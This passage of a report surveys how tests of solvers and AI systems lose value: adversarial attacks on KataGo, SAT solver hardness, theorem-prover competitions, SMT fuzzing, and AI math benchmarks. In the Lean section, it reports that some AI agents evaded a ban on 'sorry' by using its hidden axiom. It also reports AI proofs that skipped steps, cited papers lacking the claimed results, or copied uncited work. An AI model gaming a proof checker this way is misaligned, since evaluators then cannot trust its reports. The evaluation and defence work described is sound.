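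Heavy training on known positions suited this project because the starting position never changes. But someone attacking KataGo in a game can change the size of the ring, the stones inside it or its place on the board. Tseng and colleagues note that these changes seem subtle to human players and make the attack little harder or easier for them to stop.

### Could a longer list of positions finish the repair?

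In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The outcome of a ring fight can depend on how many liberties each group has, which of them are shared, how large the eyes are, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Six such features with four possibilities each would give 4,096 combinations. The network seems to need examples of most combinations, while people can often understand the idea from a few examples.

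A list of old failures can show that a patch works on those failures and that later training hasn't undone it. New rings are a better test of whether KataGo has learned the general idea, but they don't test for other weaknesses, such as the gift attack. Tseng and colleagues consider a freshly trained adversary the real test of a defence. Even that can't prove a program is safe, because an adversary may get stuck before it finds a weakness. Three adversaries in the nine-round experiment did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on, but the final adversary beat all three versions.

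This kind of test takes a lot of computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues still see some hope, because KataGo needed little computing power to learn to stop each fixed attack. They suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could provide enough variety for a full defence. The newest version they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to later versions.

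## Why do small crafted formulas defeat solvers that handle huge industrial ones?

The ring attacks beat KataGo in most games, but nobody has proved that they must work against every network of its kind. For some expert-built formulas, mathematicians have proved that the usual kind of SAT solver needs an enormous number of steps, whatever settings its developers choose, even though a person can see the answer at once.

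A SAT solver takes a formula written as a list of *clauses* and looks for values of the variables that make every clause true. Each clause is a set of conditions joined by "or", such as "x or not y". *Resolution* is a rule for combining two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. From "v or w" and "not v or u" it follows that "w or u", because v can satisfy only one of the two clauses, so w or u must satisfy the other. If resolution produces an empty clause, no values can satisfy the formula. For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" give "x", and combining this with "not x" gives the empty clause.

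Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), which Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, describe roughly as follows:

1. The solver guesses a value for a variable.
2. It fills in every value that this forces. If all but one of the conditions in a clause are false, the last one has to be true.
3. If some clause becomes false, the solver works out which earlier values caused the conflict and adds a new clause that rules out the combination.
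4. It takes back some of its guesses and continues.

Each clause the solver adds follows from the existing ones by resolution, so when it proves a formula unsatisfiable, it has built a resolution proof. It can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof. Better guesses and a better rule for restarting the search don't lower this limit.

### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

The standard example is the pigeonhole principle. If 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, at least one hole contains two pigeons. Encoding the opposite, that every pigeon can have a hole to itself, gives an unsatisfiable formula. In lecture notes on proof length, Worrell uses one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and the variable is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. This gives 11 × 10 = 110 variables. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to have a hole. For each of the 10 holes, another 55 clauses, one per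 pair of pigeons, forbid both from sitting there. The total is 11 + 550 = 561 clauses.

A person solves the pigeonhole problem by counting, but resolution has no direct way to count. Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that the length of the shortest resolution proof is not bounded by any polynomial in the length of the formula. In the usual modern form of the theorem, a proof for n holes needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0 and all large enough n.

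The theorem describes how proof length grows with the number of holes, so it doesn't rule out a solver succeeding with 10 holes. One known resolution proof takes roughly n³ · 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for 10 holes. For 50 holes, the formula still has only 2,550 variables, but the same proof would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ steps, or about 4,500 years at a billion steps per second.

The formulas are hard only for this method of reasoning. Haken notes that *extended resolution*, which can introduce new variables as abbreviations, has proofs of polynomial length. Such a proof can remove one pigeon and one hole at a time, using new variables to describe each smaller arrangement. At each step, the pigeon in the last hole moves to the last pigeon's hole, and the last pigeon leaves. This repeats until two pigeons have to share one hole.

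Solvers can also use symmetry. All the pigeons are interchangeable, so a program can add clauses that fix an order among them. These clauses don't follow by resolution, so Haken's limit no longer applies to the solver. BreakID, a symmetry-breaking tool, won a contest prize for crafted formulas in 2013 when combined with the solver Glucose. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner among ordinary single-processor solvers was "satsuma-iter+kissat", which uses the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma and solved 276 formulas. Developers could attack this weakness because they understood it, though these wins don't show that the pigeonhole formulas inspired the tools.

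### Did the same solvers win on crafted and industrial formulas?

Formula size predicted difficulty as poorly in the 2017 SAT contest as it had in 2011. Elffers, Giráldez Cru and colleagues (2018), in *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks*, report that a solver proved a formula with 8,905,808 variables unsatisfiable in about 69 minutes, while no solver solved one with 222 variables within the 83-minute limit.

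The contests long gave separate medals for application, crafted and random formulas. The SAT Competition's list of past results gives these overall winners, by processor time for 2011:

| Year | Application | Crafted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | zChaff | zChaff | OKSolver |
| 2003 | Forklift | Satzoo | Kcnfs |
| 2004 | Zchaff 2004 | March-eq | AdaptNovelty |
| 2005 | SatELiteGTI | Vallst | kcnf-2004 |
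| 2007 | Rsat | SATzilla CRAFTED | SATzilla RANDOM |
| 2009 | precosat | clasp | SATzilla2009_R |
| 2011 | glucose | 3S | 3S |
| 2013 | Lingeling aqw | BreakIDGlucose 1 | CSHCrandMC |

Only zChaff won both the application and crafted classes in the same year, and no solver won both application and random. But counting only first places exaggerates how differently solvers perform across classes. SatELiteGTI came second on crafted formulas in 2005, and Lingeling won the application class and came second in the crafted class in 2014.

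Järvisalo and colleagues explain why different solver designs do best on different classes of formula. On application formulas, the winners combined clause learning with powerful simplification before the search and frequent restarts. Many crafted formulas were built to be hard for resolution, so these refinements helped little, and the solver that searched fastest usually won. On satisfiable random formulas, the best programs gave every variable a value at the start and then kept changing a few of them. Clause-learning solvers did rather poorly on these random formulas.

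Some entries were *portfolios*, which choose among several solvers or run them side by side. SATzilla's developers entered a different portfolio for each class. Järvisalo and colleagues point out that a portfolio of previous winners can easily do well without solving any formula that earlier solvers could not.

In 2016 the application and crafted formulas shared a main track, with an extra prize for the best solver on each type. MapleCOMSPS won the application prize and TC_Glucose won the crafted one. The proportion of each type can decide which solver wins a combined ranking, so someone choosing a solver for chip designs would still want the separate results.

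Contest organizers also have to guard against overfitting. According to a 2018 workshop abstract in EasyChair's *POS-18*, solver evaluations rarely use cross-validation or other safeguards against it. For 2026, the SAT Competition required each team in the main track to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten had to be too hard for the old solver MiniSat to solve within a minute, but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This rule brings in formulas that the other teams haven't tuned on. It also lets each team submit formulas that suit its own solver, although with enough teams no single one should benefit much.

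### Which parts of a solver do crafted formulas test?

Pigeonhole formulas are of little use for improving a clause-learning search, because even a perfect search would take too long on them. Elffers and colleagues therefore chose formulas that have short resolution proofs but are tricky in other ways. A solver that runs out of time on one of these has missed a short proof that it could in principle have found.

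Nordström and his colleagues built a solver with switches for its main features and ran it on families of formulas in many sizes. The theory predicted which feature each family should strain. The experiments covered 1,127 formulas and 672 combinations of settings, and took more than 500,000 hours of computation (Nordström, 2018).

Researchers had debated whether clause learning helps mainly by guiding a solver's next guesses. Tests on formulas that are, in theory, exponentially hard without learned clauses answered the question. The guidance matters, but storing the clauses proved essential on these formulas, and a solver that threw them away did disastrously.

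Solvers can't keep every clause they learn, because checking them all takes time. On formulas for which theory predicts a trade-off between memory and proof length, MiniSat's small memory made it time out almost immediately. Many solvers keep the clauses that have been most active in recent conflicts, but this was hardly better than choosing at random. Choosing by the number of separate levels of guesses a clause connects was clearly better.

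The most dramatic result came from changing how the solver chooses its next variable. Solvers commonly favor variables from recent conflicts, and a *decay factor* sets how long older conflicts keep their influence. One family of formulas encodes the false statement that a finite ordered set has no smallest element. These formulas were impossible to solve when older conflicts kept their influence for a long time, but very easy when that influence faded sooner. For two other families, longer influence worked better. Averaging results over mixed formulas could have hidden both effects.

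Elffers and colleagues also found a fault in a generally good rule for restarts. Solvers regularly drop their current guesses and start again, keeping what they have learned. Adaptive rules for when to restart often beat fixed schedules, but on some families of formulas the rule wrongly indicated that a solution was close, so the solver stopped restarting. The researchers suggest combining an adaptive rule with a fixed schedule. However, one family, about groups of mutually connected points in a graph, could be solved well only without restarts, and they couldn't explain why.

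Shrinking the formulas enough to run them sometimes removed their theoretical guarantees, so other properties may have caused some of the results. All the formulas were unsatisfiable, whereas solvers in use also have to find solutions. Nordström lists a similar study on industrial formulas as future work. The experiments are good evidence about how each feature can fail, but until someone does that study, developers can't use them to determine which setting is best for industry.

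### What makes an industrial formula easy?

Size can be a good guide to solving time among formulas from one source, but it is nearly useless across a mixed collection. In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) tried to predict solving times from the numbers of variables and clauses and the ratio between them. These accounted for 3% of the variation in solving time among 1,237 application formulas and 4% among 753 crafted ones, but 84% among 4,968 formulas produced by a single program-testing tool.

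Another explanation is that industrial formulas are easier because their variables form *communities*, groups with many clauses inside each group and few between groups. Mull and colleagues showed that community structure alone doesn't make a formula easy. Their construction adds harmless clauses to any hard formula to connect all its variables, then combines many copies of the result, each with its own variables. Because the copies share no variables, the combined formula has almost perfect community structure, but it is at least as hard as the original. They also proved that some random formulas designed to imitate industrial communities need exponentially long resolution proofs.

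Two papers from 2026 propose a different property, the *proofdoor*, which fits hardware checking especially well. A formula about 50 steps of a chip's operation can be cut into 50 chunks, one for each step. After working through the first few chunks, a solver needs to keep only what they imply about the variables they share with later chunks, a summary called an *interpolant*. A proofdoor consists of a division of an unsatisfiable formula into chunks and an interpolant at every cut.

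Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, proved that a formula with n variables has a resolution proof whose size is at most proportional to

n · 3^(w+s) · k · c

Here k is the number of chunks, c is the largest number of clauses in a summary, w measures how tangled the clauses within a chunk are, and s is how many clauses of the previous summary each new summary clause depends on. If w and s both equal log₂ n, then 3^(w+s) is about n^3.17, so the proof grows only polynomially when k and c are proportional to n. If w and s grew in proportion to n, the bound would be exponential.

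Combined with Haken's theorem, this means that large pigeonhole formulas can't have small proofdoors, however they are cut up. Singh and colleagues also showed that cutting an arithmetic formula badly can force exponentially large summaries, even when a good cut keeps them small. Finding a small proofdoor is a hard problem, and their result about solvers assumes a solver that makes ideal guesses.

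In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how solving time grew for 766 industrial hardware-checking problems, using formulas that covered 1 to 100 steps of each. Over that range, solving time grew roughly linearly for 333 problems, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148, almost a fifth of the total. The other 17 were unclassified. A test set with only one short formula from each problem would not have shown this exponential growth.

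Community structure was equally strong in the linear and exponential groups, so it couldn't explain the difference. Proofdoors explained it better, since the summaries mostly stayed small in the linear group and grew exponentially in the exponential group. In one problem, solving time grew exponentially for odd numbers of steps but linearly for even ones, and the size of the summaries followed the same pattern.

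Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the solver learned the equivalent of each summary in order as it worked. With one method of computing summaries, 48 of 60 checks on linear problems and 4 of 28 on exponential ones finished within the time limit. The solver learned them all in order in 41 of the 48 and 3 of the 4, which is hardly a difference. A second method gave 102 of 133 for linear problems and 7 of 18 for exponential ones, which is better evidence of a difference, although most of the exponential checks timed out there too.

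In a more direct test, they shuffled the clauses of easy formulas and occasionally swapped true and false for a variable. This left the underlying problems unchanged, but solving them took 738% longer on average. Of the problems for which they could still compute summaries, only 28% kept linear growth in their size. Industrial formulas therefore seem to be easy partly because a solver can follow the order in which engineers' tools write them down. A test on shuffled formulas would be noticeably harder for a solver than its ordinary work.

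### Can a public problem library stay a fair test?

First-order theorem provers handle a richer language than SAT solvers, one that allows statements about all objects of some kind. A typical task is to prove that a group is commutative if every element is its own inverse. Developers compare these provers on the TPTP library (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), which Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner began in 1993. It now has more than 20,000 problems from mathematics, software verification and other fields, so it mixes crafted puzzles with problems that arose in people's work.

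Each problem's difficulty rating is the share of state-of-the-art provers that fail to solve it. If three out of ten fail, the rating is 0.3. A prover doesn't count as state of the art if another one solves everything it does and more. The maintainers recalculate the ratings as provers improve, so a problem rated 1 can eventually drop to 0.

The annual CASC competition uses these ratings to choose its problems, normally those rated between 0.21 and 0.99. This removes problems that nearly every prover solves and those that none can. Because the range stays fixed while the ratings fall, the contest keeps moving to harder problems and is slow to saturate, but scores from different years can't be compared directly. The choice of problems also depends on which provers failed before, as in the language tests that Bowman and Dahl criticised, though those tests relied on a single reference model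 and the CASC ratings draw on many provers.

Several rules are meant to prevent tuning to known problems:

- The organisers draw the problems at random from the eligible ones, and favour problems that are new to the library until these fill half of each category.
- They limit the number of very similar problems and exclude any that someone designed to suit or hinder a particular prover.
- They remove comments, reorder the formulas and reverse some equations, so that a prover can't easily recognise a problem by its text.
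- Provers may not store information about individual problems or choose a strategy for a particular one. Developers can use machine learning if it generalises beyond single problems.

These rules deal well with memorised answers but can't do much about slower overfitting, in which developers spend years keeping whatever settings solve the most TPTP problems. Most strong provers try a schedule of different strategies, which developers usually build by running the prover on TPTP. A new problem about groups may closely resemble hundreds of old ones.

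The prover Vampire has won the main first-order division for most of the past two decades. Many of the problems were new each time, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the wins. But the wins don't show how much of its lead Vampire would keep in a field that the library hardly covers. To measure that, an evaluator would have to hold back a whole field instead of individual problems, as with the families of chess fortresses.

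### Wrong answers in solvers that pass their tests

When a solver runs out of time on a pigeonhole formula, the user knows there is no answer yet. A *soundness bug*, which makes a solver report a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable or the reverse, is much more dangerous. An engineer might use a solver to check whether a chip can ever reach a faulty state, get a wrong "no", and manufacture the flawed chip.

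Early SAT solvers often had such bugs. Järvisalo and colleagues recall that many solvers crashed or gave incorrect answers in the 2002 contest. A false claim that a formula was unsatisfiable was harder to catch than a false solution, because in the main contest the organisers noticed the error only if they already knew that the formula had a solution.

Solvers must now supply evidence for both answers. SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires a solver in the main track to write out a proof whenever it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, and a separate checker then checks the proof. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) add in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that a formula counts as unsolved if the checker runs out of time. This catches a wrong answer on any formula in the contest, even if nobody suspects a particular bug. But checking can reduce performance. KIT also entered a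 version of its parallel solver that checked proofs while it ran, and this version did considerably worse overall, though it also used a different solver internally.

CASC's organisers test provers before the contest on statements that don't follow from their assumptions. A prover that "proves" one of them has to be repaired or withdrawn. These tests cover only the statements that the organisers try.

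SMT solvers, the kind that compete in SMT-COMP, need many special rules for numbers, text and other data, which leaves more room for mistakes. Their developers keep *regression tests*, many based on old bug reports, and rerun them when the program changes. In 2020, Winterer, Zhang and Su used *fuzzing*, the automatic generation of many unusual inputs, to look for bugs that these tests had missed.

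Their *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* describes a way to make a new formula whose correct answer is known in advance. Suppose one formula says x > 0 and another says y < 0. Both are satisfiable, for example with x = 1 and y = −1. The program introduces a third number, z = x + y, and replaces x with z − y and y with z − x. The combined formula is

z − y > 0 and z − x < 0

The new formula looks different from its parents, but x = 1, y = −1 and z = 0 must satisfy it, so a solver that reports it as unsatisfiable is wrong. Real parent formulas are much longer, and the program replaces only some occurrences of each variable, which tangles the parents together in ways a human author would be unlikely to write.

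In four months, this method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two of the most widely used SMT solvers, and 29 of them were soundness bugs. The developers had fixed 41 by the time of the paper.

The same three researchers then tried an even simpler method in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*. They took existing formulas and swapped one operator for another of the same type, such as "greater than" for "at least". A swap can change the correct answer, so they gave each new formula to both solvers and looked for disagreements, crashes, and solutions that didn't work.

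| | Formula fusion | Operator swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Testing period | 4 months | 1 year |
| Confirmed bugs | 45 | 819 |
| Soundness bugs among them | 29 | 184 |
| Bugs fixed by publication | 41 | 685 |

The two methods ran for different periods and under different settings, so the totals don't show which is more efficient. Unlike fusion, operator swaps also miss a bug when both solvers make the same mistake, because their answers still agree.

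Both solvers had passed their regular tests with these bugs in place. The regression tests were good at stopping old bugs from coming back, and the counts leave out every mistake that developers caught with them before anyone else saw it. But a case written for one old bug may reveal little about how a solver handles a formula that differs from it by a single symbol. Of the 819 bugs, 489 appeared in the solvers' default modes, so they weren't confined to obscure settings. It is harder to say how many would have affected ordinary users, because random changes produce formulas regardless of how often people need them.

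## How well have expert-written problems measured AI theorem provers?

A soundness bug in an SMT solver can go unnoticed if the solver answers only yes or no. AI systems that prove theorems in Lean have to write out the whole proof, and Lean's kernel checks every step. Most of these systems use a language model, roughly as follows:

1. A person or a program translates the theorem into Lean and leaves the proof blank.
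2. The model writes a proof, usually as a series of *tactics*, which are commands that change what is left to prove. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, it can write them as 2k and 2m, give k + m as half of their sum, and leave the algebra to a tactic.
3. Lean runs the commands and reports any step that fails, along with what was still left to prove at that point.
4. The model uses the report to try again. It may also split the theorem into smaller statements, called *lemmas*, and prove those first.

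Logical Intelligence, the developer of the prover Aleph, reports on its *Aleph prover* page that Aleph needed an average of about 18 lemmas and six hours per proof on a set of university contest problems.

A model can guess freely because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, but evaluators still have to guard against tricks. Some agents that Letson and colleagues tested got around the ban on "sorry" by using the hidden axiom behind it, so the researchers added a script to remove the axiom. Comparator, a stricter checker from the organisation that develops Lean, accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement the evaluator supplied, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel.

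### Is it the right theorem?

No checker can verify that the Lean statement means what the mathematician meant. For example, "a − b + b = a" is true for all integers. But Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. If a translator uses natural numbers by mistake, the statement becomes false, because when a is 3 and b is 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5.

Mistakes of this kind turned up in miniF2F, a widely used collection of school and olympiad problems in formal language. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 problems that were unprovable as written because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong function. PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Aleph disproved 15 of its formal statements, about 2% of the set. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph also suggested corrections and proved the corrected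 versions.

A strong prover can expose a false statement by disproving it. A translation that makes a problem too easy is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds. The audit of miniF2F also found such problems, and provers' scores on them fell when the auditors restored the full difficulty.

Checking that a Lean statement matches the original problem is usually much less work than checking a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems, including a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of that theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that this leaves little room for a rigged statement. But 42% of the 372 results came with complete Lean proofs,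 and four days after the release no one had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems.

### How quickly did models solve the expert-written sets?

Letson and colleagues considered the contest benchmarks MiniF2F and PutnamBench saturated in early 2026. The leading score on PutnamBench rose from 70% in September 2025 (Wizwand, *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*) to 95% in December (Logical Intelligence).

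FrontierMath lasted longer as a test, at least in Tier 4, its hardest part. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems for the test, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores in between come from *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, both by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test.

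| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 (70%) |
| PutnamBench | December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 (95%) |
| PutnamBench | August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 (100%) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
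| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

PutnamBench can still separate weaker provers, so it can be useful to developers of small models even though it no longer distinguishes the leaders. In September 2025, Hilbert had solved 70% of the problems, the open-source Goedel-Prover-V2 13%, and a small version of Kimina-Prover 1.5%. Systems that all reach 100% can also be compared by cost. Aleph's proofs cost $74 on average, and the most expensive cost $1,469.

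FrontierMath grades final answers rather than proofs. The model can run Python code, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. This makes grading automatic, but a model can get full marks by spotting a pattern it couldn't prove. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% therefore shows that it can find the answers to these problems, which may be easier than writing correct proofs.

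### What happens when the answer key is wrong?

In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 |

If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, because an error in a problem doesn't always change the answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed broadly similar. The jump from 38% to 97.6% therefore reflects both better models and corrections to the answer key.

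As with Reinfeld's chess positions, errors in the answer key matter most when scores are high. Suppose 5 of 100 answers in the key are wrong. A model that solves half of the other 95 problems has about 48 real failures and 5 false ones, so the errors hardly matter. A model that solves all but two of the 95 has 2 real failures and 5 false ones, so most of its apparent failures come from errors in the key.

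Such mistakes can also make models look less capable than they are. From many repeated runs on the old version, Epoch AI had estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Some of the remaining problems may have had wrong answers in the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly answered one public problem as written, but the question contained an error.

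The many errors in such difficult problems are unsurprising, because few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days, and those who can may make the same mistake as its author. Strong models can help find errors, as Aleph did in PutnamBench, but an evaluator who investigates only the problems that models fail will miss answer keys that wrongly give models credit.

### Did the developers have the problems?

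Solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available online, so a language model may have seen many of them in training. Knowing the argument helps a model write a formal proof, though it isn't enough. A new exam is a better test because its solutions have not yet been published. In December 2025 the company Axiom received the Putnam problems as each part of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all 12 in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom's prover is a different system from Aleph, but the result makes it unlikely that high scores on Putnam problems come mainly from memorised solutions.

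FrontierMath keeps its problems private, but OpenAI paid for its development and has access to many of them. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch kept the rest to itself and compared the scores:

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Held by OpenAI | Held back by Epoch |
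|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 is the opposite of what a leak would produce. But the groups are so small that a modest advantage could go undetected. The question matters less for GPT-6 Astra, which missed only one Tier 4 problem in total and so must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI had never seen.

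### Can provers finish the proofs that people leave open?

A contest problem is self-contained, whereas a theorem in a large Lean project may depend on the project's own definitions and lemmas. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) collects theorems from real projects and textbooks with the surrounding code, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Models that could read the preceding code did much better than models that saw only the current goal. Hu and colleagues found that miniF2F doesn't measure the ability to use this code, so a high score there may not carry over to project work.

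The theorems in miniCTX already had proofs, which later models could have seen. The unfinished proofs in SorryDB had no known solution in the project when Letson and colleagues collected them. They tested provers available around the start of 2026 on a sample of 1,000 gaps in these proofs. Some provers made 32 separate attempts without feedback, while others made up to 16 attempts and received Lean's error messages after each failure.

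| Prover | Solved in 32 separate attempts | Solved in up to 16 attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina Prover 8B | 7.7% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 11.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemini Flash 3 with a library search tool | – | 30.3% |

All the provers together solved 35.7% of the gaps. Standard Lean tactics, with no language model, solved 8.4%, including a few that none of the language models solved.

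Goedel-Prover-V2 is one of the few systems with published scores on both kinds of task. It scored 11.3% on SorryDB and 13% on PutnamBench, but these similar scores don't show that the two sets are equally difficult for it. SorryDB contains many easy gaps, and Goedel-Prover-V2 did only slightly better there than the ready-made tactics. The tests also differed in the number of attempts and the use of feedback.

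On SorryDB, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina, which had been trained mainly on contest mathematics, did relatively well on gaps from benchmark projects and worse on other kinds. General-purpose models beat both of them overall. This suggests that contest scores had exaggerated how useful the specialised provers would be to someone working on a Lean project. But Letson and colleagues mention two other possible reasons for the specialised provers' weaker results. These provers had learned older versions of Lean, and they had been trained to prove whole theorems instead of filling gaps in the middle of a proof.

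Filling a gap in a project can require working from the project's own definitions. One gap, in a project about Brownian motion, needed a proof that a certain kind of continuity survives when the values are squared. The search tool helped overall, but on this task Gemini with the tool looked for a ready-made lemma and used one that didn't exist. Without the tool, it read the project's definition and built the proof from that.

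Nobody knows the highest possible score on SorryDB. People leave "sorry" in a draft before they know whether the statement is true, so some of the gaps may be impossible to fill. The models in the table are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do considerably better. Letson and colleagues plan a new snapshot every six months. They expect the gaps to get harder as mathematicians use provers to fill the easy ones, which should delay saturation. Scores from different years will then be hard to compare, as they are in the contest for classical provers because of its fixed difficulty range.

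### Research questions with unpublished answers

Much of mathematics is hard to state in Lean because Lean doesn't yet have the necessary definitions. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests ordinary written proofs instead. *First Proof* (2026) proposes using questions that came up in a mathematician's own research and that the mathematician has solved but not yet posted online. Each question therefore arose naturally and has an answer, and no model can have read its proof.

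The first batch of First Proof problems, in February 2026, was an informal experiment in which anyone could try ten questions. For the second, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help during the attempts. Thirty experts then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system received a passing grade.

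The questions were not a random sample of research, since each had to call for some nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their questions on several strong models, which solved none of the ten included in the test. The organisers dropped two candidates at this stage because the answers followed quickly from published results. This screening introduced some of the bias that comes from choosing problems a particular model fails, although it removed only a few questions.

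The referees found that several solutions to one problem followed the contributor's earlier paper, in places line by line, without citing it. Other solutions explained the routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest step, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. A Lean checker would have rejected the skipped steps, but it doesn't check for plagiarism or clear writing.

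The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems and allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven of the ten problems, and that ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. In the second batch, OpenAI's entry was GPT-5.5 Pro, which solved five problems, and ProofCouncil solved seven.

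The best systems are therefore close to saturating the test after only three batches, but it clearly separates them from Kimi K3. With ten problems, a difference of two could easily be luck. Astra's ten attempts cost only $36, while the grading took about 30 experts, who will have to repeat the work for the next batch in January 2027.

### What can an open problem show?

The most natural test of research ability is a question that mathematicians want answered and can't answer themselves. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they had a Lean version the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late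 1970s. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported.

No model could have memorised these proofs, because nobody had written them. A single success also shows that the ability exists, which a high score on contest problems cannot. But it doesn't show how often the same model would solve a comparable problem, and developers choose which results to announce. As the mathematician Terence Tao observed, "Successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

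OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from its August 2026 announcement, presents "a selection of ten results". In a comment reprinted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. Without that number, readers can't calculate the model's success rate, which would be far higher if it had tried 15 problems than if it had tried 1,000.

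The October release allowed a rough estimate of the solve rate. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and 372 of them, about 9%, had results. The company considered 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it posed. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Rates like these mean little unless the developer also publishes the list of problems and the computing power it spent on each.

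Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's questions, chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open. His selection gave 68 conjectures written in Lean. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

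At this level of difficulty, a test can fail to separate systems because nearly all of them score zero. Astra's lead of two successes to none could be chance, but it resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, which makes the lead more convincing. With larger budgets it resolved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000 for all attempts. The scores may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before rebuilding the necessary background in Lean.

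GPT-6 Astra's results differ enormously between the tests:

| Test | Source of the problems | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Experts wrote them for the test | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third batch | Contributors' unpublished research | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Prominent open problems | 2 of 68 |

The tests also required different outputs (an answer, a written proof or a Lean proof) and had different budgets, so the table doesn't show that natural problems are always harder than invented ones. Bloom picked his problems for their difficulty, which makes them what this report calls mined hard cases in other domains.

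### A random sample of conjectures

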